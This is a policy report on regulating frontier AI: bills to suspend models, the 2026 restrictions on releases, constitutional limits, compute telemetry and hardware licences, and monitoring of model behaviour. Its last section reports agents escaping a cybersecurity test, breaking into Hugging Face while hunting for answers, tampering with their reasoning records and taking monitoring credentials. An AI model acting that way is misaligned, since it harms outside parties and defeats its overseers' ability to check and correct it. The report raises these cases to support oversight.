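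Going to court can be quick, since the ordinary federal rules let a judge issue a restraining order without hearing the other side, for up to 14 days at first. Proof is the greater difficulty, because officials would have to persuade a judge with no technical training that a model which had not yet harmed anyone was about to do enormous damage. Anthropic also has an interest here, since the Commerce Department restricted two of its models in June. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's policy framework that month was broader. It called for government authority to block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks, listed four categories of such risk, and covered models above 10^25 operations from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

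Under the AI Act, the Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model when this is necessary and appropriate, and can fine a developer that ignores the request. There is no fixed time limit. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, but the measure stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

None of these schemes includes a developer's licence that a regulator could revoke. If Congress created one, the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies act, would supply default rules. Before revoking a licence, an agency must give the holder written notice and an opportunity to comply, unless the violation was wilful or public health or safety requires otherwise. Where a statute calls for a formal hearing, the agency usually must show that its case is more likely true than not, and a court can review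 the result. Revocation has no end date, so the developer would have to apply again.

| Scheme | Who decides | What they must show | How long it lasts | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission | That restriction, withdrawal or recall is necessary and appropriate | No fixed limit | EU courts |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | Secretary of Commerce | Present or impending catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Hearing in the department, then district court after a final order |
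| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 people killed or badly hurt, from three sources | As the court orders | A judge decides before any restriction |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | That a covered incident has occurred | No expiry date | Petition within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days |
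| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (Senate) | Department of Energy runs the tests | Failure to take part or to supply material | Until the developer complies; programme ends after seven years | No clause on appeals |
| Secure A.I. Development Act (Senate bill) | NSA receives the model but cannot block it | Failure to register or give access | Access at least 21 days before release | NSA guidance is not binding |

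Senate leaders have discussed another power to block releases. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Majority Leader John Thune was negotiating with Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, on a bill that would let the government stop certain unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. The senators had published no text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power to give the government. Newsquawk (2026) later relayed a report, based on unnamed sources, that disagreements with Anthropic had put the deal on hold.

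### How Washington controlled releases in 2026

While Congress considered these bills, the Trump administration was influencing when companies released their models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. On June 2, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to let the government assess the cyber capabilities of their most advanced models. Rep. Lieu's office describes the scheme as voluntary and says it gives the government access up to 30 days before wider release. The order said that nothing in the relevant section authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

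Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Export controls restrict transfers abroad and to foreign nationals inside the country, so a company that can't check the nationality of every user may have to close a service to everyone. The public lost access to both models. The controls lasted until June 30.

On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said it was doing so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly. This account comes mainly from the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The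 think tank opposes the administration, but its paper quotes the order and OpenAI's statements directly.

In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework that the June order had called for, but did not publish it. Sen. Warner and four other Democratic senators wrote to ask the administration how it judged a model's risk to national security. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Warner's office, called the government's responses to the Anthropic and OpenAI models "haphazard".

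### Whether this was a licence

The legal prohibition was the only one of the three marks of a licence that was missing. No law or published rule barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 openly on June 26. But there were conditions, because OpenAI limited the preview to partners known to the government and waited 12 days for approval. Officials had also just shown that they could take a model away from the public, which has much the same effect as withdrawing a licence. The practice can fairly be called de facto licensing, because it had two of the three marks and fear of export controls deterred an open launch in place of a legal prohibition.

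The government has a reasonable case. Its June order disclaimed a licensing requirement, but only for the section containing the disclaimer, and export controls rest on separate legislation, so the two measures don't strictly contradict each other. Officials had grounds to worry about a model that could find ways into other people's computers, and they had no statute designed for such a case. Both restrictions were brief, and OpenAI could have refused the request. An official might add that publishing the details of a cyber test would help people cheat on it or copy its methods. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

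Critics object mainly to the president's discretion. Without published criteria, the president could approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's, or let one political party use a new model before an election but not the other. They also doubt that a company can freely refuse a request two weeks after the government has pulled a rival's models. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had labelled a "supply chain risk".

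The critics seem right about the method, whatever the merits of the two decisions. The June controls showed that officials would suspend a leading model, which should make later threats more credible. But a sanction deters violations only if companies know what counts as one. Without a published rule, a developer's safest course is to stay on good terms with the administration, which does not by itself make its models safer. A company that gives in to an informal request also gets no written reasons and has no decision to appeal.

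The FRONTIER Act is partly an answer to this. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only under the Act, and any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable. The Secretary would have to send each order to congressional committees within three days and publish final orders. These rules would have been of limited help in June, because both restrictions were shorter than the 45 days that a provisional order can last and could have ended before a court reviewed the evidence. An administration could also impose export controls again and give foreign policy as its reason, and officials could still ask a company to wait.

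### Constitutional limits

American courts treat computer code as speech in at least some circumstances. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. It is less clear whether it also protects model weights, which are billions of numbers that no person can read. If it does, requiring a licence to publish them is a prior restraint, which courts distrust more than punishment after publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), on film censorship, the Supreme Court said that a censor must decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and get a prompt ruling from a judge. Anthropic's draft would fit that standard fairly well. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the Secretary but delays judicial review. Restrictions on openly released weights would be more vulnerable to this challenge than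 restrictions on a paid service, which looks more like ordinary commerce.

Conditions on what a model may say would be at even greater risk. There is a strong safety justification for a rule against helping people make biological weapons, but not for one about a model's political opinions. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could secretly demand changes to those opinions as a condition of approval.

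A court can also strike down an official decision because of the motive behind it. On August 27, 2026, a federal court in California ruled that the Defense Department's "supply chain risk" label was unlawful retaliation against Anthropic, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Anthropic had insisted on safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous lethal weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the court held that the First Amendment protected its right to do so. The ruling wasn't about the June export controls, but any developer that loses a licence after a dispute with the government is likely to make the same argument. A regulator could answer that argument more easily if it had published its criteria and given written reasons.

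The Fifth Amendment requires due process before the government takes away property, but not always a hearing first. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld immediate closures of mines that posed an imminent danger, since the owners could get a prompt hearing afterwards. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act resembles these closures. The AI Kill Switch Act is more vulnerable to a due process challenge because its orders never expire and the department can reject a petition by ignoring it. The same amendment protects trade secrets, as the Court recognised in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), so a developer forced to give its weights to the NSA or the Energy Department might claim compensation if the government disclosed them.

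The Fourth Amendment may limit inspections. Since *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), federal safety inspectors have generally needed a warrant to enter a workplace if the owner objects. The Supreme Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, but in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it said it had recognised only four, including firearms dealing and mining. A licensing statute could make consent to inspections a condition of the licence, and a long-standing licensing system might eventually bring AI within the exception.

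An agency that imposes fines itself can violate the right to a jury trial. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud in its own tribunal. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by requiring the Attorney General to sue in court. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would impose fines of up to $20 million a day after a hearing in the department, and a company would very likely challenge that. The government could reply that the bill creates a new public duty unlike fraud, an argument courts have sometimes accepted for doing without a jury.

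A company could challenge the use of export controls to decide when Americans may use an American model, on the ground that the executive lacks that power. A president needs authority from the Constitution or from Congress, and the Supreme Court has been sceptical of agencies that claim sweeping new powers under old statutes. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such decisions from ordinary judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company has fewer grounds on which to sue.

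### Staff and expertise

None of these powers is useful until someone evaluates the models. Suppose a thorough review takes ten specialists six weeks, or 60 person-weeks. The projection on Mondaq implies at least 57 new models a year above 10^26 operations between 2027 and 2030. Reviewing each of them once would take about 3,400 person-weeks a year, or about 75 people working full-time.

That is a small office by government standards, but the deadlines would be harder to meet than the total suggests. Warner's bill guarantees only 21 days, in which the same review would need 20 specialists at once, and competitors often release models within days of each other. The office would also need spare staff for emergencies and lawyers who could defend its decisions.

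No single agency has all the relevant expertise. The NSA knows about hacking, the Energy Department's laboratories know about nuclear weapons, and the Commerce Department employs AI safety researchers. According to Stan, the senators disagreed mainly over who should run the safety tests. Money is another problem because the Hawley-Blumenthal bill provides no new funding, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out. The Energy Department would therefore have to start a demanding new programme with its existing budget.

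The FRONTIER Act would move much of the work to the licensed verifiers and let the Under Secretary call on expert panels. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year after the first suitable verifier was licensed to hire one. The Secretary could issue emergency orders from the day the bill became law, but about eighteen months could pass before any verifier had to start work. Until then, officials would have to rely on incident reports and whatever they could find out themselves.

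The bill also gives the Secretary an odd incentive not to publish methods for technical assessments. The Secretary must prepare an assessment before making a finding, but only if the Secretary has already published those methods. Congress could fix this by setting a deadline for publishing them.

Who makes the decisions matters as much as how many staff the regulator has. A Secretary of Commerce serves at the president's pleasure and runs a department that also promotes American business. Critics already question the department's independence. In November 2026, House Democrats began investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Secretary Howard Lutnick's family had influenced his decisions on chip exports (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An investigation does not establish wrongdoing, but a licensing authority would make decisions worth far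 more than most export permits, and companies that lost out would look for conflicts of this kind.

### After the November election

None of the American bills had become law by early December 2026. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December House vote on a combined package (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will have to start again in the new one. The law firm Crowell & Moring expected the remaining weeks to produce restrictions on chip exports, if anything (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

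The FRONTIER Act still has the broadest support of the bills that would create a power to suspend models, with 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. Its weak point may be that the current text would stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Trahan is now rewriting the bill. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

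Lieu plans to push his kill switch bill again, and Moran, its Republican co-author, now co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Crowell & Moring says it would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. The pause could lead to a full licensing system if the new agency decided when development could resume.

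The party split in Congress makes a compromise, or no law at all, more likely than a strong law. The Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 they normally need to end debate. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, and the Democrats will have at least 259 in the House. Trump may well veto a strong bill. In September he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He would also have a practical reason to veto the FRONTIER Act, whose limits on the executive would remove some of the discretion his administration used in June.

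Congress can investigate without the president's signature. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena the unpublished August framework and question officials about the Anthropic and OpenAI decisions. The administration could resist by claiming executive privilege, and a court fight over that claim could take months.

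## Telemetry on chips, data centres and training runs

Telemetry is data sent automatically to an outside party. A household electricity meter, for example, may send a reading to the supplier every half hour, and American nuclear plants send reactor data to their regulator in an emergency. A frontier AI regulator could collect telemetry from the computers on which developers train and run their models.

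Telemetry reaches a regulator continuously, without anyone at the company writing it. Periodic filings, such as the disclosure statements in New York and Illinois, contain what a company's employees chose to write, perhaps months after the event. Auditors examine records on an agreed schedule, and inspectors see a site only on the day they visit. However, the company usually owns the equipment that produces telemetry, so an inspector still has to check that the equipment works and that nobody has altered it.

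Governments do not yet collect this kind of data on training. Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and the UK had all relied on computation figures supplied by developers and had no independent technical way to check them. A developer near a compute threshold therefore calculates the figure used to determine whether the law applies to it.

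### What could be reported, and by whom

No single party holds all the information a regulator would want.

| Information | Who could report it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Chip maker, data centre operator or the chip itself | What the chips are computing |
| Power draw | Data centre operator or electricity supplier | Whether the work is AI training |
| Hours of chip use | Cloud provider, or the developer if it owns the machines | The customer's use of other providers |
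| Customer identity | Cloud provider | What the customer is doing |
| Start, size and end of a training run | Developer, and perhaps one day the chip | How dangerous the model is |

Telemetry is much less useful without the customer's identity. The provider checks identity when somebody opens an account, so it is not strictly telemetry itself.

Ansari rates billing records and basic power monitoring as usable now. Cloud providers already record which chips each customer uses, for how long and how the chips are connected, because they need this to bill customers and detect fraud. Software can use such data to guess whether a job is AI training. Ansari cites classifiers that were right 95% of the time across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested them on customers trying to disguise their work.

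Even a classifier with 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 50 are AI training, and the classifier correctly identifies 95% of each kind. It would flag about 95 jobs as training, and half of those flags would be wrong. A regulator could use such a list to decide whom to question, but would need more evidence before punishing anyone.

Developers that own their data centres are harder to monitor because no cloud provider can report on them to the regulator. A licence could require them to keep the same records as a cloud provider. The regulator would then want at least one figure from an outside source, most obviously the electricity supplier.

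### How quickly a training run passes a threshold

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they average 40% of their maximum speed, a proportion known as utilisation. Together they perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

At that rate, the run passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 in about 3 days and the American states' threshold of 10^26 in about 29 days. A developer that reports quarterly could start and finish such a run between two reports.

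Now suppose the developer reports a utilisation of 20%. The run then appears to need 58 days to reach 10^26. On day 29, when the true total passes the threshold, the reported total is 5 × 10^25. A regulator could confirm the chip count and the length of the run and still miss the error in utilisation.

A power meter might expose it, because chips generally draw more power when they do more arithmetic. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) recommends power as a cross-check on other reported figures, since it is difficult to falsify without physically modifying the equipment. If the site drew 60 megawatts during earlier work at 20% utilisation and draws 85 now, the developer needs to explain the increase. The cause could be innocent, because moving data and cooling the building also take power. Ansari found no published study of how often power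 monitoring mistakes other work for training. A mismatch would therefore justify an inspection more easily than a fine.

Power data are less useful when a developer misstates what its computation is for. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer that claims to use 20% of its computation for training and 80% for answering users' questions, while using the whole site for one training run. With that false split, the reported total on day 29 in the earlier example would be only 2 × 10^25. The chips would be busy either way, but a large training run needs large numbers of them to exchange data constantly, so network traffic records could help reveal the difference.

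The regulator could also require the developer to account for all of its computing capacity. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls this "compute accounting". The developer documents every job it ran and shows that the total matches what its data centres could have performed. If the documented jobs account for only half the capacity, the developer has to prove that the remaining chips were idle.

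### Checks on cloud customers

At the speed and utilisation assumed above, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for cloud providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the legal threshold. Providers would not need to look at the customer's data or code. With a warning at 10%, or 7 million chip-hours, the provider would learn about a run on 100,000 chips within three days.

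No provider can see what a customer is doing elsewhere. Only an authority that received records from every provider could add up a customer's total use, and it would need to know who ultimately owned each customer. Providers in other countries might not have to supply records.

The US government has recently turned to customer checks to enforce its export controls. Lau and colleagues report that Chinese developers had been renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, and that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on November 16, 2026 to close this loophole. *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs* (Moran, 2026) reports that the chip maker is applying the new rules and supports legislation to authorise them. This support suggests that the department's present authority may be open to challenge.

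These rules apply to foreign customers, so they would not reveal an American company training a model without a licence. But a provider that has built a system for checking foreign customers could extend it to domestic ones fairly cheaply.

### Early attempts to verify training runs

In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above a compute threshold. It also covered computing clusters with fast internal networks and a capacity above 10^20 operations per second, which is the theoretical maximum of the hypothetical site with 100,000 chips. The order also called for American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order showed that such reporting was feasible, but not that the reports would be reliable if a company had a reason to mislead the government.

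Researchers were meanwhile looking for ways to check such reports. Belfield describes a 2023 proposal by Shavit in which an auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work it is doing.

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), James Petrie proposed using firmware, the low-level software built into a device, to disable chips that lacked an unused licence from a regulator. He thought existing chips might support this within a year.

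Other projects aimed to produce a trustworthy record of training. Petrie and Aarne describe work by the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab on software that uses security keys stored in the hardware to sign a record of the programs and data a machine has loaded. An auditor can check the signatures against the developer's logs. This makes a record hard to forge, but a developer can run other software that keeps no record. Petrie and Aarne think the software may still be secure enough for domestic regulation, because a company would have trouble hiding from its own government a major effort to defeat it.

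### A licence that the chip checks

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a more ambitious design that Petrie and colleagues set out in 2025 for ARIA, a British government research agency. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller processor. This "guarantee processor" would monitor the data going in and out of the AI chip and could disable the chip.

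The design could enforce many kinds of rule, including a time-limited licence to operate. The licence would be a short digital message signed by an authority. The authority would keep a secret key for signing licences, and each guarantee processor would hold a matching public key, which can verify a signature but can't produce one. Based on the two flexHEG reports, renewal would work roughly as follows:

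1. The guarantee processor uses a secure clock to measure how long the chip has operated since its last licence.
2. Before the licence expires, the operator asks the authority for another. The authority can first demand evidence, such as an audit or records showing that the chip's recent use followed the rules.
3. If the authority is satisfied, it signs a new licence, which states how long it lasts and the oldest version of the rules that the chip may use.
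4. The operator delivers the licence to the chip. It can do this by any channel, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection.
5. The guarantee processor checks the signature and the version number. If the chip's rules are out of date, the processor blocks it until the operator installs the update.
6. If no valid licence arrives in time, the processor stops the chip or limits it to a few basic uses.

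The authority revokes permission by declining to renew it. Petrie and colleagues argue that no other kind of remote off-switch is reliable, because a chip's owner could block an order to stop from reaching the chip.

The length of the licence therefore determines how fast the authority can act. Petrie and colleagues mention three months as a possible interval for compulsory updates. In 90 days, the site with 100,000 chips could complete three runs of 10^26 FLOP. If licences lasted a week, it could perform at most about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP after the authority decided to stop it. But weekly renewal would mean more work for operators and a greater risk that a missed licence delivery would halt legitimate work.

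A licence could apply to all use of a chip or only to training runs above a threshold. The narrower version would interfere less with ordinary computing, but the chips would have to keep a joint count of the computation used to produce a model. A simple running total can count the same operations twice. In Petrie and Aarne's example, a chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If the first chip adds the reported 3,000 to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the true figure is 3,000.

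One proposal is for each chip to record how much computation every other chip has contributed to a training run. The log for a million chips would take only about 30 megabytes. But the count could still be too low if the run's inputs included the results of earlier computation. To address this, auditors could verify where outside data came from, or the system could delay using it.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a different design, in which each licence permits a set amount of computation. Thousands of security circuits would be spread through a chip, each controlling a small but essential part of its work. Each circuit's allowance would be zero when the chip was switched on, rise with each new licence and fall with each operation. Each circuit would also generate a random number that its next licence had to match, so nobody could reuse a licence. According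 to Petrie, 10,000 such circuits would take up less than 1% of the area of a current Nvidia chip.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also proposes a fixed computing budget for each chip and names forged licences as a key risk. In the example above, a run of 10^26 FLOP uses only 10^21 FLOP on each chip, so a budget per chip limits the size of a training run only if the authority also knows how many chips are working together.

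### What nobody has built

Neither design exists as a finished product. When Petrie and Aarne wrote their report in April 2025, there was a flexHEG prototype that took detailed power measurements, but the complete system depended on four further projects:

- an enclosure that would show signs of tampering, which they thought would take 2 to 10 person-years to adapt from existing methods;
- a guarantee processor that outsiders could inspect and trust, at 10 to 40 person-years for the design and a few more to study existing processors;
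- an accurate log of the operations that many chips perform together, at about 24 person-years;
- software to decide from the log whether the work complied with a rule, at 4 person-years for basic rules and 10 or more for complicated ones.

These estimates add up to between 40 and 90 person-years, excluding the work of combining the parts and testing them in a working data centre. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a major outside project would cost $10 million to $100 million, which is small compared with the cost of a frontier data centre. Time is a greater constraint than money. They thought deployment could take two to four years if engineers could add the system to existing equipment. If chip makers had to build it into new designs, it could take 3.7 to 7.9 years for those chips to displace older ones in frontier development.

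Ansari's review of April 2026 classed counting operations on the chip as a technology that still needed research and had no working prototype. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters that track operations, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and Ansari considers them a weak defence against anyone determined to alter the figures. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that even if new chips had all the necessary features, older ones would keep running for years with limited guarantees or none. A regulator that wants telemetry before about 2030 should plan to get it mainly from data centre records and power meters.

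### Chip-location checks in late 2026

Chip location is the only measurement Congress is close to requiring, though the requirement is meant to stop chip smuggling to China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method using trusted "landmark servers" at known locations. A server sends a signal to a chip, the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the reply took.

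The delay before a chip answers limits how far away it can be. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre and has to go there and back, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Slow equipment can make a chip seem further away than it is, but the speed of light limits how early an answer can arrive. Petrie and colleagues say the method can usually identify only the country, which is enough for export controls. Engineers have already demonstrated the method on H100 chips.

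The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location and chip makers to report credible information that their products had been diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

That same month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays his interview with MIT Technology Review, notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed his account.

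The bill would also accept site inspections or sworn statements as proof of location. According to Infobae, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September that signals from the chips would be the cheapest option. MIT Technology Review considers these signals the hardest to evade.

Supporters now want to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that by mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. The Senate version includes the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Pressure grew in November after reports about Megaspeed, a Singapore customer of Nvidia that is under criminal investigation in the United States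 for alleged smuggling. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. Leaders of both parties in the House have since supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill, but the Trump administration had not endorsed the measures by November 11.

On November 30, before Congress acted, Nvidia said that some overseas cloud companies would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as the single site in the example above. Nvidia also plans to visit customers after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not announced penalties for customers who don't comply.

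Verifying the location of chips would help a licensing authority keep a register of large clusters, but would not show what the chips were doing. The Chip Security Act also would not let anyone switch off a chip found in the wrong country. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. That would put something like the flexHEG licence into American law years before the most secure version of the hardware is likely to be ready.

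### Objections and replies

Developers worry that telemetry could expose trade secrets. A competitor could use the start date and size of a training run to estimate when to expect a new model and how much the developer has spent on it. Under the FlexHEG design, a guarantee processor could keep the details on the chip and sign only a short statement, for instance that a model took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Such a statement would be enough to enforce a compute threshold.

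A machine can't check some rules, such as a requirement that training be safe, so a person would have to read detailed logs. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving regulators access only after a delay, or keeping the logs on site, like an aircraft's flight recorder, unless there is an accident. Keeping them on site protects secrets well but gives up the early warning that makes telemetry useful.

A reporting system could become a security risk, because a connection that sends data out of a data centre might also leak a model's weights. Petrie and Aarne propose bringing licences in through data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Reports to the regulator would need a separate outgoing channel, which operators could restrict to small messages in a fixed format.

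The keys that sign licences need even more protection. Anyone who stole them could authorise any chip that accepted them, and if someone destroyed every copy, the chips could stop working permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several independent parties to approve each signature. To guard against network failures, licences could last for days and operators could have a backup way to deliver them.

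The cost of telemetry depends heavily on the type. Billing and power data already exist, so collecting them should be cheap. The actual cost of flexHEG is unknown, but Petrie and Aarne guess that developers could accept a 1–2% increase in data centre costs in ordinary circumstances, and 5% if regulations required it. On a $10 billion data centre, 5% is $500 million. False alarms could also be expensive. If chips rent for $2 an hour each, wrongly stopping 100,000 of them for a day wastes $4.8 million.

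The most serious objection to hardware licences is that a government could abuse them. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the rules could cheaply exert great power over how people use the chips. They suggest requiring several parties to approve each rule, and guaranteeing that some basic uses would continue without a licence. With such a guarantee, however, the authority could not reliably fix a mistake in rules it had promised never to change. Alternatively, governments could use the hardware only to verify what developers had done, with no power to stop a chip.

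These safeguards make the most sense in a treaty, where rival states would watch each other. Within one country, the government might hold all the keys. The executive branch could then stop a developer's chips by letting a weekly licence lapse, without issuing an order that a court could review. A legislature that adopts such licences should treat a refusal to renew as a suspension, which requires written reasons and a quick appeal. The chips should keep running during the appeal unless the danger is immediate. For ordinary domestic licensing, the risk of abuse probably outweighs the benefit of an automatic off-switch, since officials can already send inspectors to a data centre or ask a court to close it.

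The last objection is that training compute is becoming a less reliable indicator of danger. Compute thresholds go out of date as training becomes more efficient, and Ansari lists training across several sites as another threat to monitoring. Belfield says his own proposals would be much less compelling if either trend went far enough. Petrie and colleagues accept that flexHEG could govern only the frontier, because some compute will always lie outside the system.

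This weakens the case for expensive hardware that would take most of a decade to spread. It matters less for simple records of chips, power and customers, which a regulator could still use to see who had enough computing power to run a great many copies of a model, including models that the developer uses only internally. But a regulator cannot tell what a computation is for by measuring it. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model searching software for security flaws. The chips do the same arithmetic whether the user plans to repair the flaws or exploit them, so a regulator concerned about misuse also needs data on how people use the model and how it behaves.

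## Telemetry on how models behave

Data on computation can't show what a model can do, how its developer uses it internally, or whether it acts outside its instructions. For example, such data would not have revealed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was giving cybersecurity tests to a group of agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step). According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for the test answers. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally and did not intend to release.

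The software around a model also affects how dangerous it is. After the breach, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and tools. A count of FLOP does not show what software surrounds the model, so it can miss large differences in risk between uses of the same weights on the same chips.

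### Signals worth collecting

| Signal | What a regulator could learn | How it could arrive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | What a model can do | After each test | The developer chooses the tests, and a model may behave better when tested |
| Safeguard failures | How often filters and monitors miss something or staff switch them off | Running count | Covers only the failures someone noticed |
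| Logs of agents' actions | Whether an agent went beyond its task | Full logs on site, with automatic alerts | Enormous volume |
| Outside network connections | Whether an isolated test reached the internet | Immediate alert | Some legitimate work needs the internet |
| Scale of internal deployment | How many copies run, and how much they do unsupervised | Daily or weekly totals | Does not show whether the work is harmful |

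Network connections are probably the best thing to monitor first because the rule can be simple. If a developer declares that a test has no internet access, any connection to the internet means something has gone wrong, and nobody has to work out what the model was trying to do. The alert could consist of a time, a test number and a destination.

Logs contain much more, and can include a model's commands and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out while working. When OpenAI searched these records after the breach, it found that cheating had increased during the training runs that contributed to the incident, and that models sometimes tried to erase or alter records of how they had reached an answer. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. A developer should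 therefore keep a second copy of its logs where the agents cannot reach it.

The scale of internal deployment matters most when models help to build their successors. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would make large developers file confidential figures every quarter on how far they have automated their own research. They would have to report any material change within four business days. Without these reports, ARI argues, capabilities could grow faster than a regulator can revise its safety standards.

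Most of these signals could reach a regulator continuously, whereas an incident report comes only after someone at the company has noticed an event, investigated it and decided that it meets a legal definition. For developers' internal use of their models, California relies instead on the risk summaries that large developers send the state, which contain less if the developer assesses fewer risks. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

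### How soon developers must report an incident

In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's law, which takes effect in January, will allow 72 hours for incident reports.

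The EU's AI Act requires a report "without undue delay". The code of practice that OpenAI and other developers have signed sets deadlines for the initial report, which run from the time the developer learns of its model's involvement:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious harm.

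Federal proposals in the United States rely more on outside checkers. Anthropic's draft bill would give evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk, and the FRONTIER Act would have verifiers report at least every six months.

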